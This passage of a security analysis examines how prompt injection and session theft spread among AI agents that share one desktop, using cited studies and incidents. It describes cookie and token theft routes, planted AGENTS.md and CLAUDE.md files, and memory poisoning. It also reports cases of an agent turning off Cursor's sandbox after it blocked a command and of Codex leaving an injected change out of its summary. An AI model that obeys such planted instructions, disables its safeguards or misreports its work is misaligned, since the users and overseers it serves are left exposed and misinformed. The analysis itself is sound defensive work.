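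Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, describe how Unix systems can do something similar: a small launcher program opens the output file and passes the open file to the compiler, so the compiler never needs authority over the directory.

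Agent A resembles the compiler, and the supplier's page resembles the user who named the billing file. A harness could give A control of one browser window with no logins instead of the whole browser. If A then tried to click in the payroll window, the attempt would fail.

Capabilities would help agent C less. It needs mailbox access for its job, and a malicious email can contain instructions to misuse that access. The compiler's code kept statistics and debugging output apart, whereas C's model processes the employee's request and the stranger's email together. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, by Rajani, Garg and Rezk, formally defines when a program is free of such attacks and relates this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted operations. C would have trouble meeting any strict version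 of that condition, because outsiders' emails are supposed to influence its replies.

One agent can also become another's confused deputy. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks permission for an action and asks a second agent that has it. The second agent complies because models tend to treat requests from other agents as authorized. So even if the company removed A's own path to the mailbox, A could still reach it through C, provided C accepted A's requests.

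### How much sharing adds

A simple calculation with invented inputs shows how much difference sharing can make. Suppose the company now has *n* = 10 agents, and each has a probability *p* = 0.01 of being compromised by something it reads in a month. This *p* differs from the attack success rates measured in tests because it also depends on how often an agent encounters an attack. Assume that the ten risks are independent, and that a compromised agent exposes each of the others with probability *q*. An agent counts as exposed if the attacker can use its accounts, files or task.

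An agent stays safe if it is not compromised itself, which has probability 1 − *p*, and none of the other *n* − 1 agents is both compromised and exposes it. Each of those agents meets both conditions with probability *qp*. The expected number of exposed agents is therefore *n*[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *qp*)^(*n* − 1)]. Full separation means *q* = 0, and full sharing means *q* = 1.

| Arrangement | Formula | Expected exposed agents |
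|---|---|---|
| Fully separated | *np* | 0.10 |
| Partly separated, *q* = 0.1 | *n*[1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *qp*)^(*n* − 1)] | 0.19 |
| Fully shared | *n*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*) | 0.96 |

In all three arrangements, the chance that at least one agent is compromised by content it reads itself is about 9.6%. If that happens under full sharing, the attacker gets all ten agents instead of the usual one. When *p* is small, full sharing multiplies the expected number of compromised agents by nearly *n*.

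The middle row allows only one hop. If every newly exposed agent is compromised and gets the same 10% chance against each of the rest, the expected number rises from 0.19 to about 0.30. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, study this kind of contagion in large fleets of agents. Using numbers that are also illustrative, they find a threshold that depends on how the agents are connected, which operators can influence by dividing the fleet into segments. They also warn that a compromised agent may persuade others as well as attack them technically, in which case segmenting technical connections may not contain the outbreak.

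There seems to be no published measurement of *q* for a shared desktop. Reid and colleagues describe an accident that suggests it can exceed zero even between separate computers. In the AI Village, a public experiment, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file with a plausible name in a shared folder, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The case shows how readily agents can believe a file another agent has left, but it provides no estimate for injections because nobody was attacking them.

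The assumption of independence may be the weakest part of the calculation. If all ten agents use the same model and open the same poisoned page, the page may compromise all of them or none. If it compromises all of them with probability 0.01, the expected number compromised is 0.10 whether or not they share a desktop. Nagaraj and Lee similarly conclude that a fleet built on one model carries a shared risk that adding agents can't reduce. Using different models may help only partly. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, though the study didn't test injections.

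Most real cases probably fall in between. Suppose each agent has a 0.5% risk from a page that compromises all of them and another 0.5% from material that only it reads. The expected number of compromised agents is still about 0.10 with separate machines, but 0.54 on a fully shared desktop. The company's original agents read different material, so they probably share less risk than ten copies of A would.

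The agents also differ in their exposure. B rarely reads anything written by outsiders, so suppose its own risk of compromise is 0.1%, while A and C each have a risk of 1%. On a fully shared desktop, the chance that an attacker gets B's access rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. A count of exposed agents doesn't show this increase, even though B's payroll access is probably what the company would least like to lose. Nagaraj and Lee instead multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the blast radius. This would give payroll its proper weight if someone could estimate the severity.

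### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb are meant to limit the damage without estimating probabilities. One is Willison's (2025) warning, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal the data, and removing any one of them blocks the theft. The way to send data out is often hard to remove, because any web request, even one for an image, can carry stolen data. Saltzer and Schroeder called closing off this route "confinement", meaning that a borrowed program can use data but can't release it.

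The trifecta covers only data theft, but an injected agent can also delete files or make payments, so Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens it. Meta advises that, until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it changes state or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work without supervision, such as a person's approval of its actions. A "session" here is a run of the agent with one context window (the text available to the model at once), not a desktop or web login.

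Meta's examples happen to resemble the company's agents. A web research assistant may read anything and send requests anywhere, but gets no private data. An internal coding agent may use and change production systems, but reads only trusted material. An email assistant may read strangers' messages and the private inbox, but a person has to check its drafts. Judging each of the company's agents by its assignment, and assuming that an employee approves C's outgoing mail, gives this:

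| | Untrusted input | Sensitive access | Changes state or communicates externally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, supplier research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent B, payroll | No | Yes | Yes |
| Agent C, email | Yes | Yes | Only with approval |
| The whole desktop | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The desktop as a whole breaks the rule even though each agent satisfies it. A prompt injection on the supplier's page can take over A, which can then copy the salary records from B's window into a form on an outside website. The approval step for C's email doesn't prevent this, because A never uses that email.

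### Applying the rule to the whole desktop

A defender of the rule could reply that the "No" for A's sensitive access is wrong, because A can use a browser that is signed in to payroll, whereas Meta's research assistant runs in a restrictive sandbox without preloaded session data. Meta's diagram originally labelled every pair of properties "safe". Soon after publication, Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that sensitive access includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without it would be tightly sandboxed or isolated from production. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". By Ayzenberg's standard, all three agents on the shared desktop have all three properties.

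Correcting the table agent by agent still isn't enough. Suppose the company makes the "No" true by giving A its own account and a clean browser, but A and C still share a folder. An attacker takes over C with a malicious email. C can't send anything without approval, so it saves an invoice in the folder with a note asking A to upload the file to a supplier's website. A uploads it, and private data that C could access leaves the company through A. Counting a saved file as a change of state would give C all three properties, but it would also give the third property to almost any agent that produces something.

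Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue more generally that agents which are provably safe alone can behave unsafely together. Their argument concerns an abstract model of computation, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Willison (2025) also reports a demonstration by PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming tool. A poisoned integration guide caused the main agent to collect credentials and then use a browser sub-agent to send them to a malicious site. The parallel is only partial because the main agent could give the sub-agent orders, but collecting and sending were split in much the same way.

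It is better to apply the rule to the whole trust domain, meaning all the agents, accounts and storage among which one compromise could spread. This gives the right answer for the shared desktop, but it is inconvenient because the company would have to either supervise all of the agents' consequential actions or remove one property from the entire desktop. Removing untrusted input would end A's web research and C's work with outside email. Removing sensitive access would end B's work and C's. Removing external communication and changes would prevent B from updating the payroll.

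Meta also lets an agent change its pair of properties partway through a session. It may start by browsing the web and later gain access to internal systems if it permanently loses its ability to communicate. On a shared desktop, turning off A's communication leaves the other agents' routes open, so the change would have to apply to the whole domain as well.

Splitting the desktop into three domains would let more of the work continue, but the company would have to decide what counts as a link between domains. If every exchange of data counts, the domain soon includes most of the company. If only shared logins count, the rule doesn't cover the folder that A and C used. A sensible compromise is to allow narrow exchanges, such as the structured handoffs that Reid and colleagues recommend. Agents would then pass each other fixed fields, like those that can keep planning apart from reading, instead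 of free text. Someone would still have to judge whether each exchange is narrow enough, because the rule doesn't specify this.

Separating the agents onto different machines does not help with agent C if the company wants it to answer customers on its own. C would read strangers' emails, search a private mailbox and send messages outside the company, so it would have all three properties even if it were alone on a machine. Under Meta's rule, a person or some other reliable check would have to approve its replies. Meta acknowledges that the rule fits such background work poorly.

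## How one agent can use or steal another's web sessions

If agent A is compromised, it can use the browser on the company's machine to act within the employee's payroll and mailbox sessions. It can also copy the session tokens and send them to the attacker, who can then use the accounts from another computer.

An attacker who acts through A needs A to keep running and obeying, and loses access when the company shuts down the desktop. A copied token works without A, so the attacker can keep using it even after the company has cleaned the machine, until the token expires or someone revokes it. Browser makers have recently made tokens much harder to copy, but they have done less to prevent an attacker from misusing a session from within the desktop.

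### Why a session token works for whoever holds it

When the employee signs in to payroll, the site creates a long random value, records it next to her name and sends it to her browser as a cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site. The site looks up the value and treats the request as hers. Google calls such cookies bearer tokens because the site accepts them without checking that the sender is the party it gave them to.

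The employee's password and phone code don't protect against cookie theft. Google's *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* notes that the theft happens after login, so it bypasses two-factor authentication, and that the cookie still works after someone removes the malware that took it.

Cookies are only one of the places in a browser profile where a session, or the means to start one, can be found:

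| Store | What it holds | What a copy gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Most session tokens | Access to the account until the token expires |
| Site storage | A website's settings and, in some web apps, the access token itself | The same access, if the app keeps its token there |
| IndexedDB | A website's larger databases, such as mail for offline reading, and sometimes tokens | Private data, and sometimes access |
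| Service-worker caches | Pages and responses that a site's background script has saved | Seldom a token, but possibly private pages |
| Saved passwords | Passwords the user asked the browser to remember | A new session, unless the site also wants a code |

Protections designed for cookies don't cover the other stores. If the payroll site keeps its token in site storage, encrypting the cookies won't protect that token.

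### Opening the shared browser

If A opens the payroll site in a new tab of the shared browser, the browser attaches the employee's cookie as usual, even if B's window is closed. Jones and colleagues treat this as normal for a computer-use agent, and assume in their threat model that it has authenticated cookies and never has to log in again between tasks.

*Mind the Web* (2025), a study of browser agents, describes how an attacker can exploit such a login further. An injection can direct the agent to read out a password that the browser has filled into a form. It can also direct the agent to start a password reset from inside the session and send the recovery message to the attacker. The attacker would then have lasting access to the account without needing to copy a token.

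Some products separate an agent's tabs from the user's only visually. The security company Pluto Security analyzed the March 2026 Mac version of Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent. Cowork runs code inside a virtual machine, but it browses outside that machine, through an optional extension in the user's own Chrome. The extension puts the agent's tabs in a separate group, which makes them easy to watch, but they use the same profile and cookies as the user's other tabs. Anthropic discloses this design. An operating system would not block this access, because the browser is using its own data.

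### What the operating systems allow

The other routes depend more on the operating system. The table gives the usual defaults for a program that runs without administrator rights in the same desktop session and under the same account as its target. Linux has two columns for its two common display systems, the older X11 and the newer Wayland. Details vary between versions and distributions.

| Route | Windows | macOS | Linux with X11 | Linux with Wayland |
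|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the account's files | Allowed | Mostly allowed; some folders, such as Documents, need approval | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reading another program's environment variables | Allowed | Mostly allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reading the clipboard | Allowed | Traditionally allowed; newer versions can alert the user | Allowed | Normally only for the window in focus |
| Capturing other windows | Allowed | Needs approval | Allowed | Usually needs approval |
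| Sending clicks and keys to other windows | Allowed, except to programs with higher privileges | Needs approval | Allowed | Usually needs approval |
| Reading other windows through accessibility | Allowed, with the same exception | Needs approval | Usually allowed | Usually allowed, through a channel separate from the display |

X11 dates from a time when people trusted every program they ran, so it lets any program connected to the display watch and control the others. Wayland removes most of that access, and macOS restricts it by asking the user for permission.

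These stricter defaults help much less against a computer-use agent than against a stray program. An agent can't work without seeing the screen and clicking on it, so the company has to grant the approval. On a Mac, the approval goes to an application, here the harness or driver that runs the agents. If one driver runs all three agents, a single approval covers them all, and macOS can't distinguish a click that A requested from one that B requested. Only the driver can then keep the agents separate.

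### Files, environment variables and logs

In a request for the web standards body W3C to review a new session protection, Rubery explained that desktop systems do little to isolate applications from one another, so malware can generally reach whatever the browser can. Agent A can do the same if its harness gives it an unrestricted command line or file tool.

Most of this access is unnecessary. *TClone* (2026), which proposes a fast way to duplicate running desktops for agents, notes that a desktop commonly holds browser cookies, keys for logging in to other computers, and tokens for online services. On a range of browser and coding tasks, people and agents used only about a quarter of the kinds of request a program can make to the operating system, and they touched a tiny fraction of the files on the disk.

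Browsers encrypt their cookie files, but this protects them only from programs that can't get the key. Windows traditionally gave the key to any program running under the user's account. On Linux, a keyring unlocked at login works in much the same way. macOS prompts the user for permission before it releases the key to a different application, which is an obstacle unless the agent can get someone to click "Allow".

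Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to supply passwords and keys for online services. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes coding agents that inherit credentials this way and run everything under a single account. If B's harness receives a payroll key as an environment variable, A may be able to read it without opening the browser.

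Logs can expose what another agent has already seen. Pluto Security found that Cowork wrote a full transcript of each task to the Mac's disk, including every tool call, the results and the model's reasoning. When a user deleted a session, the app removed the screenshots but left the transcripts of its child agents, which totaled 3.5 megabytes in the test. Child agents can't read one another's transcripts inside Cowork, but a program running outside the virtual machine under the user's account can read them all, including any secret that appeared in a file or page the agent read.

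Pluto Security stresses that the files' permissions let every account on the Mac read them, but stricter permissions on a folder above them could keep other accounts out. These permissions hardly matter for agents that share one account, because that account owns the files. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reported in July that the latest version of Cowork runs in the cloud by default, which should keep most new transcripts off the Mac. Pluto Security reports no fix for sessions that people still run locally.

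### Agents tested as operating systems

Two studies from 2026 compared agents with operating systems, whose developers have had decades to learn how to keep users and programs apart. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four assistants that people run on their own machines and extend with add-on "skills". OpenClaw is the best known. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot is a deliberately small program, and Nvidia's NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in a container.

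The researchers tried 16 attacks. They gave each assistant its own virtual machine and restored a clean copy before every test. They kept to the recommended settings where they could, and used a monitor in the operating system's kernel to detect the effects of an attack, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked within three trials. These are the results for process isolation and for access to credentials:

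| Attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read another user's secret | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Change another user's data | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| Read one skill's file from another skill | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Overwrite the agent's memory | Succeeded | Not applicable | Succeeded | Succeeded |
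| List the agent's other users | Succeeded | Succeeded | Failed | Succeeded |
| Read a secret in an environment variable | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Read a secret file in the home folder | Succeeded | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The "other user" in these tests is a second person who messages the same agent. The victim told the agent a secret, and the attacker then asked for it. The first five rows therefore cover separation inside one agent, which isn't quite the situation on the company's desktop. The last two rows are closer. Sandboxes kept three of the assistants away from credentials elsewhere on the machine, but OpenClaw, which had no sandbox by default, exposed them. Agents A, B and C have no sandbox between them, so the company's desktop resembles the OpenClaw set-up in this respect.

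Most of these tests used an open model from the Qwen family. When Pirch and colleagues switched OpenClaw to GPT-5.5, both credential attacks failed, but they hadn't tailored the attacks to the new model. With IronClaw, GPT-5.5 fetched the other user's secret but returned it only in redacted form. With OpenClaw, it disclosed the secret. A better model clearly helps, but GPT-5.5 had access to the secret in both cases, and whether it disclosed the secret varied with the software around it.

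*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers the coding agents that Pirch and colleagues had left out. The title refers to ring 0, the processor mode in which the core of an operating system runs with full privileges, because these agents run whatever the model produces with all of the user's authority. Li and colleagues looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They found 65 missing and only 11 that worked essentially as they do in an operating system. Most of these verdicts rest on documents and reasoning, but the researchers also tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running in containers with the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol.

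In one experiment, a process running under Codex CLI, Claude Code or Gemini CLI could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including keys for online services. The researchers then asked the model to read such a secret. It printed the secret in five of five runs in Codex CLI and four of five in Claude Code. In Gemini CLI it masked the secret in every run, although nothing in the product prevented the read. The model was the same in all three products, so the difference probably came from each product's instructions and tools.

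Another experiment shows why restricting one tool isn't enough. Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the project folder, even in the most permissive mode. In all five runs in that mode, the model wrote the file through the command line instead, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. If the company barred A's file tool from the browser profile but left A a command line, A might well reach the profile that way. Codex CLI does better in its stricter modes, where the operating system's kernel enforces the limits on every command.

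One agent can also influence another through its files. Each of the three products loads the transcript of an earlier session when the user resumes it. Li and colleagues added a forged record in the right format, and each product passed it to the model as a message from the user in all eight of its runs. On a shared account, one agent could write such a record into another's transcript.

These experiments show whether a boundary exists, but not how often a malicious page would lead an agent to cross it. Many of the results rest on five runs, and even five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%. Li and colleagues excluded browser and computer-use agents, so their results apply to the company's agents only as far as those agents have command lines and ordinary file access.

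### Browsers built into coding assistants

A malicious page or file can sometimes access the disk without getting a model to do anything harmful. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes flaws that the firm Forever Security found in five assistants. The assistants' makers had loosened the usual browser rules so that the AI could preview a local project or read a tab's contents.

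In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a developer asked the assistant to set up a rigged project. The assistant followed the project's instructions and offered a link to a file in it. After one click on the link, the file could read the rest of the disk. In Forever's test, it collected login keys and developer tokens and sent them out. A computer-use agent can click the link itself.

Cursor had a different flaw, which did involve the model. A web page had a command hidden behind a harmless-looking button, and the agent asked the developer to approve it. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time.

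| Product | What an attacker could do | Status on October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Run a command with the developer's privileges | Fixed on October 1 |
| GitHub Copilot | Show a false web address over a fake login page | Fixed on October 13 |
| Codex | Read the whole disk from a local file | No fix |
| VS Code | Read the whole disk from a local file | No fix |
| Claude Desktop | Read the whole disk from a local file | Apparently fixed in August |

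Anthropic declined Forever's July 23 report of the Claude Desktop flaw, saying that the developer had agreed to trust the project folder. It then accepted a report that another firm, Noma Security, filed a day later. This is probably the flaw described in Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*, which says Noma's researchers got around a first patch before Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.30096.1. Cybersecurity360's *SneakPeek* dates the fix to August. Microsoft also cited the developer's trust in the folder when it declined Forever's VS Code report, and OpenAI had not replied to the Codex report. Forever's researcher, Gal Weizman, objects that the trust prompt protects nobody, since an assistant is useless in a project that the developer hasn't trusted.

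On a shared desktop, a file opened for one agent could presumably read the other agents' documents and site storage, because all these files belong to the same account. Encrypted cookies would be safer, because the attack reads files but doesn't obtain the decryption key.

### Clipboard, screen and input

Session tokens rarely pass through the clipboard, but passwords and one-time codes do. If C copies a login code from an email to paste into a form, A can read it from the clipboard on most of the systems in the table. Password managers often clear the clipboard after a short time, which gives A less time to read a copied password.

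A screenshot can't copy a session either, because the token isn't on the screen, but it can capture salaries, login codes and password-reset links. If A's harness captures the whole screen, B's payroll window enters A's context whenever A takes a screenshot of its own work, even if nobody has attacked A. A page that A opens an hour later can then contain injected instructions to reveal this information, and limits on A's access to payroll won't protect it because it's already in A's context. Capturing one window at a time avoids this, as long as the model can't choose the window.

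Accessibility interfaces let A read the exact text of B's window, often including parts that B has scrolled out of view, though password fields normally hide their contents. By also simulating clicks and keystrokes, A can operate the payroll page without opening its own tab. As with the shared browser, A can act in the session on the desktop, but this doesn't by itself give the attacker a token to use elsewhere.

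### Browser debugging interfaces

An agent that can connect to the debugging interface of Chrome or a similar browser can use or steal another agent's web sessions. Developers use this interface to automate and test websites. A connected program can list the open tabs, run code in a page, take screenshots and request the browser's cookies. Encryption on the disk doesn't protect the cookies here, because the browser has to decrypt them for its own use.

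Google restricted Chrome's debugging interface after thieves began to use it. *Return of the Cookie Monster* (Gomez, 2026) explains that, since version 136, a program can't start Chrome with debugging on the user's normal profile and has to use a separate one, which begins without any logins. This works well for people who never automate Chrome, but an operator may create a separate profile for agents to control and then sign in to payroll there. The interface usually listens on a local network port and requires no password, so any program on the machine can connect to it, even one running under a different account.

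Gomez, who tests companies' defences by imitating attackers, also shows that a program already on the machine can switch on the interface inside a running browser that is using the user's normal profile and logins. Security software can detect this interference, but Chrome's start-up restriction doesn't prevent it.

### What device binding and app-bound encryption prevent

Google has added two protections against copied cookies. One is app-bound encryption, which Chrome uses on Windows. Packetlabs, a security-testing firm, says it ties the encrypted data to the application that owns it, so another program under the same account can no longer simply request the key from Windows. Attackers claimed to have broken it within a few months, but Gomez still says it made cookie theft significantly harder because it forced attackers to work through the browser.

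Device-bound session credentials go further, because they make a copied cookie lose its value. The process has four steps:

1. When the employee signs in, the browser creates a pair of keys. A security chip in the computer keeps the private key and won't release it.
2. The payroll site stores the matching public key and issues a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. When the cookie is about to expire, the browser uses the private key to prove that it is still on the same machine.
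4. The site checks the proof against the public key and issues a new cookie.

Google (2026) released the system for Chrome 146 on Windows in April and announced a Mac version. It argues that software alone cannot reliably stop malware from taking cookies. It reports a significant reduction in session theft but gives no figure.

If each cookie lasts 10 minutes and A copies one at a random moment, the copy works for 5 minutes on average and never for more than 10. A copy of an ordinary 30-day cookie would work for 15 days on average. But if A is still compromised, it can copy each new cookie as it arrives and supply the attacker indefinitely. Device binding therefore limits how long access lasts after the company has stopped A, but hardly restricts access while A is running.

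The protection also depends on the website and the machine. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025; updated October 2026) lists support in Chrome and Edge but no announced plans for Safari. According to Google's developer guide, *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Chrome can fall back on an ordinary long-lived cookie if the site still provides one, for example on unsupported hardware. A virtual desktop without a virtual security chip could count as unsupported hardware. Helme, who introduced the system at his own company, found two faults that turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to work. The company using the shared desktop would have to check both the desktop and the payroll site before relying on the protection.

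Even a perfect installation wouldn't stop A from opening payroll in the shared browser. When the cookie expires, that browser would provide the proof from the machine it was registered on, and the site would accept it. W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials*, aims to force malware to act locally, where defenders can detect it more easily. Preventing temporary access to a session is not among its goals.

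Acting locally is hard for ordinary malware because its author has to write code that can navigate each website. A computer-use agent can already do this. Gomez makes the same comparison, observing that it is sometimes easier to "borrow the browser the same way your friendly AI agent would". An attack through A would still be slower than one from the attacker's own computer and would leave traces on the company's machine, but those traces would look much like an agent's ordinary work.

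Passkeys, which replace passwords with keys that the device holds, have a similar limit. The Hacker News' *Google Password Manager Attacks Could Let Malware Hijack Passkey-Protected Accounts* (2026) describes research by Unit 42 on Chrome for Windows. Malware with an ordinary user's rights could get the security chip to sign a login request without extracting its key. The resulting login lacked the mark showing that a person had confirmed it with a fingerprint or PIN. GitHub checked for the mark and refused the login, but eBay accepted it until it corrected its check. Two other methods could give attackers access from their own computers. Unit 42 reported no real attacks of this kind, and each method requires malware on the machine first.

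Requiring a phone code to change bank details would work against both A and anyone with a copied cookie, as GitHub's check does. Viewing salaries would be harder to protect this way because B needs to do it all day.

### The nearest experiment

No known published experiment shows one computer-use agent taking another's web session on a shared desktop. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) describes the closest known example, an attack on a group of web agents that split up a shopping task. At checkout, the test shop reports a problem with the session. One agent searches for a fix and finds a forum post in which the attacker falsely claims that uploading the session's cookies and tokens will solve the problem. That agent passes the instructions to the others, which then adopt the attacker's goal.

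The attack shows that agents can treat stealing a session as routine troubleshooting, and that one agent's mistake can involve others. But the crew was working together for one user, whose session it already had. The researchers also put the session data at an address on the test site, so the agents didn't have to extract it from a browser. The researchers suggest that a real attacker could tell an agent to read its own cookies instead, though this may be much harder in a browser with app-bound encryption.

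Researchers could test this directly with little equipment. They could sign agent B in to a dummy payroll site, send agent A to a malicious page in the same browser, and record how often A opens the payroll site and how often it extracts a working token. Running the test with device binding on and off would show how much of the danger comes from copied tokens. The results would also give a first estimate of one part of *q*, the chance that a compromised agent exposes another.

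## How a compromised agent can redirect the others

Suppose the company gives each agent its own browser profile, so A can no longer open the payroll site. A malicious page can still get A to leave a note in the shared downloads folder, asking whoever handles payroll to replace an employee's bank details. If B reads the note and makes the change, the attacker has altered the payroll without taking over a payroll session.

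A cross-agent injection reaches a second agent (B) through something the compromised agent (A) wrote or displayed. Unlike in session theft, where A uses B's login, B acts with its own login and permissions, so its actions pass the usual checks. The operating system lets B open a file that B is allowed to open, and the payroll site receives an ordinary request from the browser that sends such requests every month. Device-bound cookies make no difference, because A doesn't copy a cookie. Even a phone code for new bank details protects less than it does against session theft, because the employee expects B to need one.

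### What carries the injection, and how long it lasts

The simplest way for A to pass instructions to B is through documents and downloads, which B reads whenever its task requires it. Coding agents, for example, routinely follow the setup steps in a project's README file. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes tests in which instructions hidden in these files led agents to send out sensitive data in up to 85% of cases. Emails and chat messages between agents work in much the same way. A visible window could also pass instructions to B, since any text that A displays enters B's context if B's harness captures the whole screen.

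Instruction files and memory stores give an attacker more influence over other agents, because agents treat their contents as the user's wishes. Codex loads AGENTS.md from the folder where it starts, and Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md. Developers use these files to explain how a project works and which tools to use. A memory store holds the agent's notes on its user and earlier tasks.

How long an attacker can influence another agent depends largely on where the injected text is placed. If the agent reads the text once in a note, it may redirect one task and then drop out of the agent's context. The same text in an instruction file or memory store can persist because the agent loads it again in later sessions. An injection replicates itself if it also makes the agent copy the text into messages or files that other agents read. An injection can persist without replicating, and an attacker who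 only wants payroll data may not need it to do either.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, describe the persistent kind of attack as a sequence of three events. A write puts attacker-influenced text into a file, a later read brings that text into a model's context, and the model then takes a high-risk action, such as sending a message or running a command. They argue that the read matters more than the write because it changes what the model decides to do. On the company's desktop, A could write the file and B could read it, so a safeguard that tracks only B's own writes would miss the attack.

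### The Downloads-folder case

In October 2026, the security firm Forever Security stopped a customer's coding agent as it tried to install a malicious package called function-color from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, the agent was working in the Downloads folder, and the instruction came from an AGENTS.md file there that was aimed at Codex and disguised as engineering guidelines. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates Forever's report to October 22.

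Nobody knows how the file got there. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* notes that the researchers assume a browser saved it from a website. This is possible. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* explains that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save files to the downloads folder without asking where to put them. It also says that the news site BleepingComputer checked a demonstration with a harmless file. In Forever's own test, a web page saved the file as the visitor left.

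The researchers then opened Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it an unrelated task. Before starting, Codex added the attacker's server to its own settings and installed the package. It ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, in an isolated virtual machine. The planted file's length (13 kilobytes) and dull tone apparently helped, because Codex refused a short request to install the package. Codex follows such a file only in a trusted folder, but Downloads becomes one once the user has worked there.

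The change to the settings does more lasting damage than the package. Help Net Security reports that the change affects the entire machine, so Codex will run the attacker's command each time it starts, even in an unrelated project. Clubic reports that the settings file is in the user's home folder, which suggests that agents under a different operating-system account would not be affected. The company's agents all run under one account, so any of them that used Codex would load the attacker's server.

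Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different attack for it. They used a CLAUDE.md file to instruct the agent to save a small settings change that sent its requests to a server they controlled instead of directly to Anthropic. They presented the change as a company's internal gateway. Each request carries the user's login token, which let the researchers use the victim's account. They could also use the server to impersonate the model and send the agent commands to run.

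Help Net Security reports that the settings change succeeded about 50% of the time and that the researchers could run code within the same session in about a fifth of tests. Clubic applies the 50% to the whole attack, including the commands. Help Net Security's version is probably more reliable because it separates the two steps. Either way, the 90% and 50% rates don't measure how well the two products resist the same attack.

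A file can also redirect Claude Code on any later start in the same folder. If Claude Code follows the file's instructions half the time and each start is independent, the attack would succeed at least once in three starts with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Real starts are probably less independent, since a model that refuses once may well refuse again.

For a shared desktop, the most worrying feature of this case is that agent A can expose agent B without obeying any injected instructions. If A opens a page that makes the browser save a file, B can load that file as instructions when it starts in the same folder. About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in Downloads at least sometimes, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser. Forever sells software that monitors agents, so its customers may not be typical. B would be safe from this route if its harness loaded no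 instruction files, or loaded them only from a folder that browsers can't write to.

Other software on the machine can also plant the file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the company's test of a malicious code library that wrote an AGENTS.md file during a project's setup. Codex followed the file's instructions, inserted a five-minute delay into the program and left the change out of its summary. OpenAI replied that this didn't significantly increase the risk beyond that of any compromised library. That is a fair answer when the library and the agent have the same powers, but it is weaker on a shared desktop, where a library that one agent installs could leave instructions for another agent with more access.

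### Poisoned memory

An attacker who can't get a browser or a library to write an agent's memory files could try to get the agent to write them. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a fictional software engineer's workspace, using Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Content from outside rarely got an agent to overwrite its own memory files.

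The researchers therefore planted malicious instructions in the files themselves and gave the agents ordinary tasks. One instruction told the agent to make every new program print the user's private login key, supposedly for a licence audit. Others were meant to make the agent use tools without authorization or promote a brand. In some runs, the agent then went through an unrelated session, in which it might tidy up its memory, before being tested again. The planted instructions could take effect immediately and in later sessions, although success varied widely with the product, the model and the attacker's goal.

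These agents seem to protect their memory mostly when they are writing to it. On a shared account, A can write to B's memory files directly, so B's resistance to changing them doesn't help. A may also resist making the change. Gadgil and colleagues don't examine how the text gets into the files, so their results don't show how often a compromised agent would write to another agent's memory.

### Injections that copy themselves

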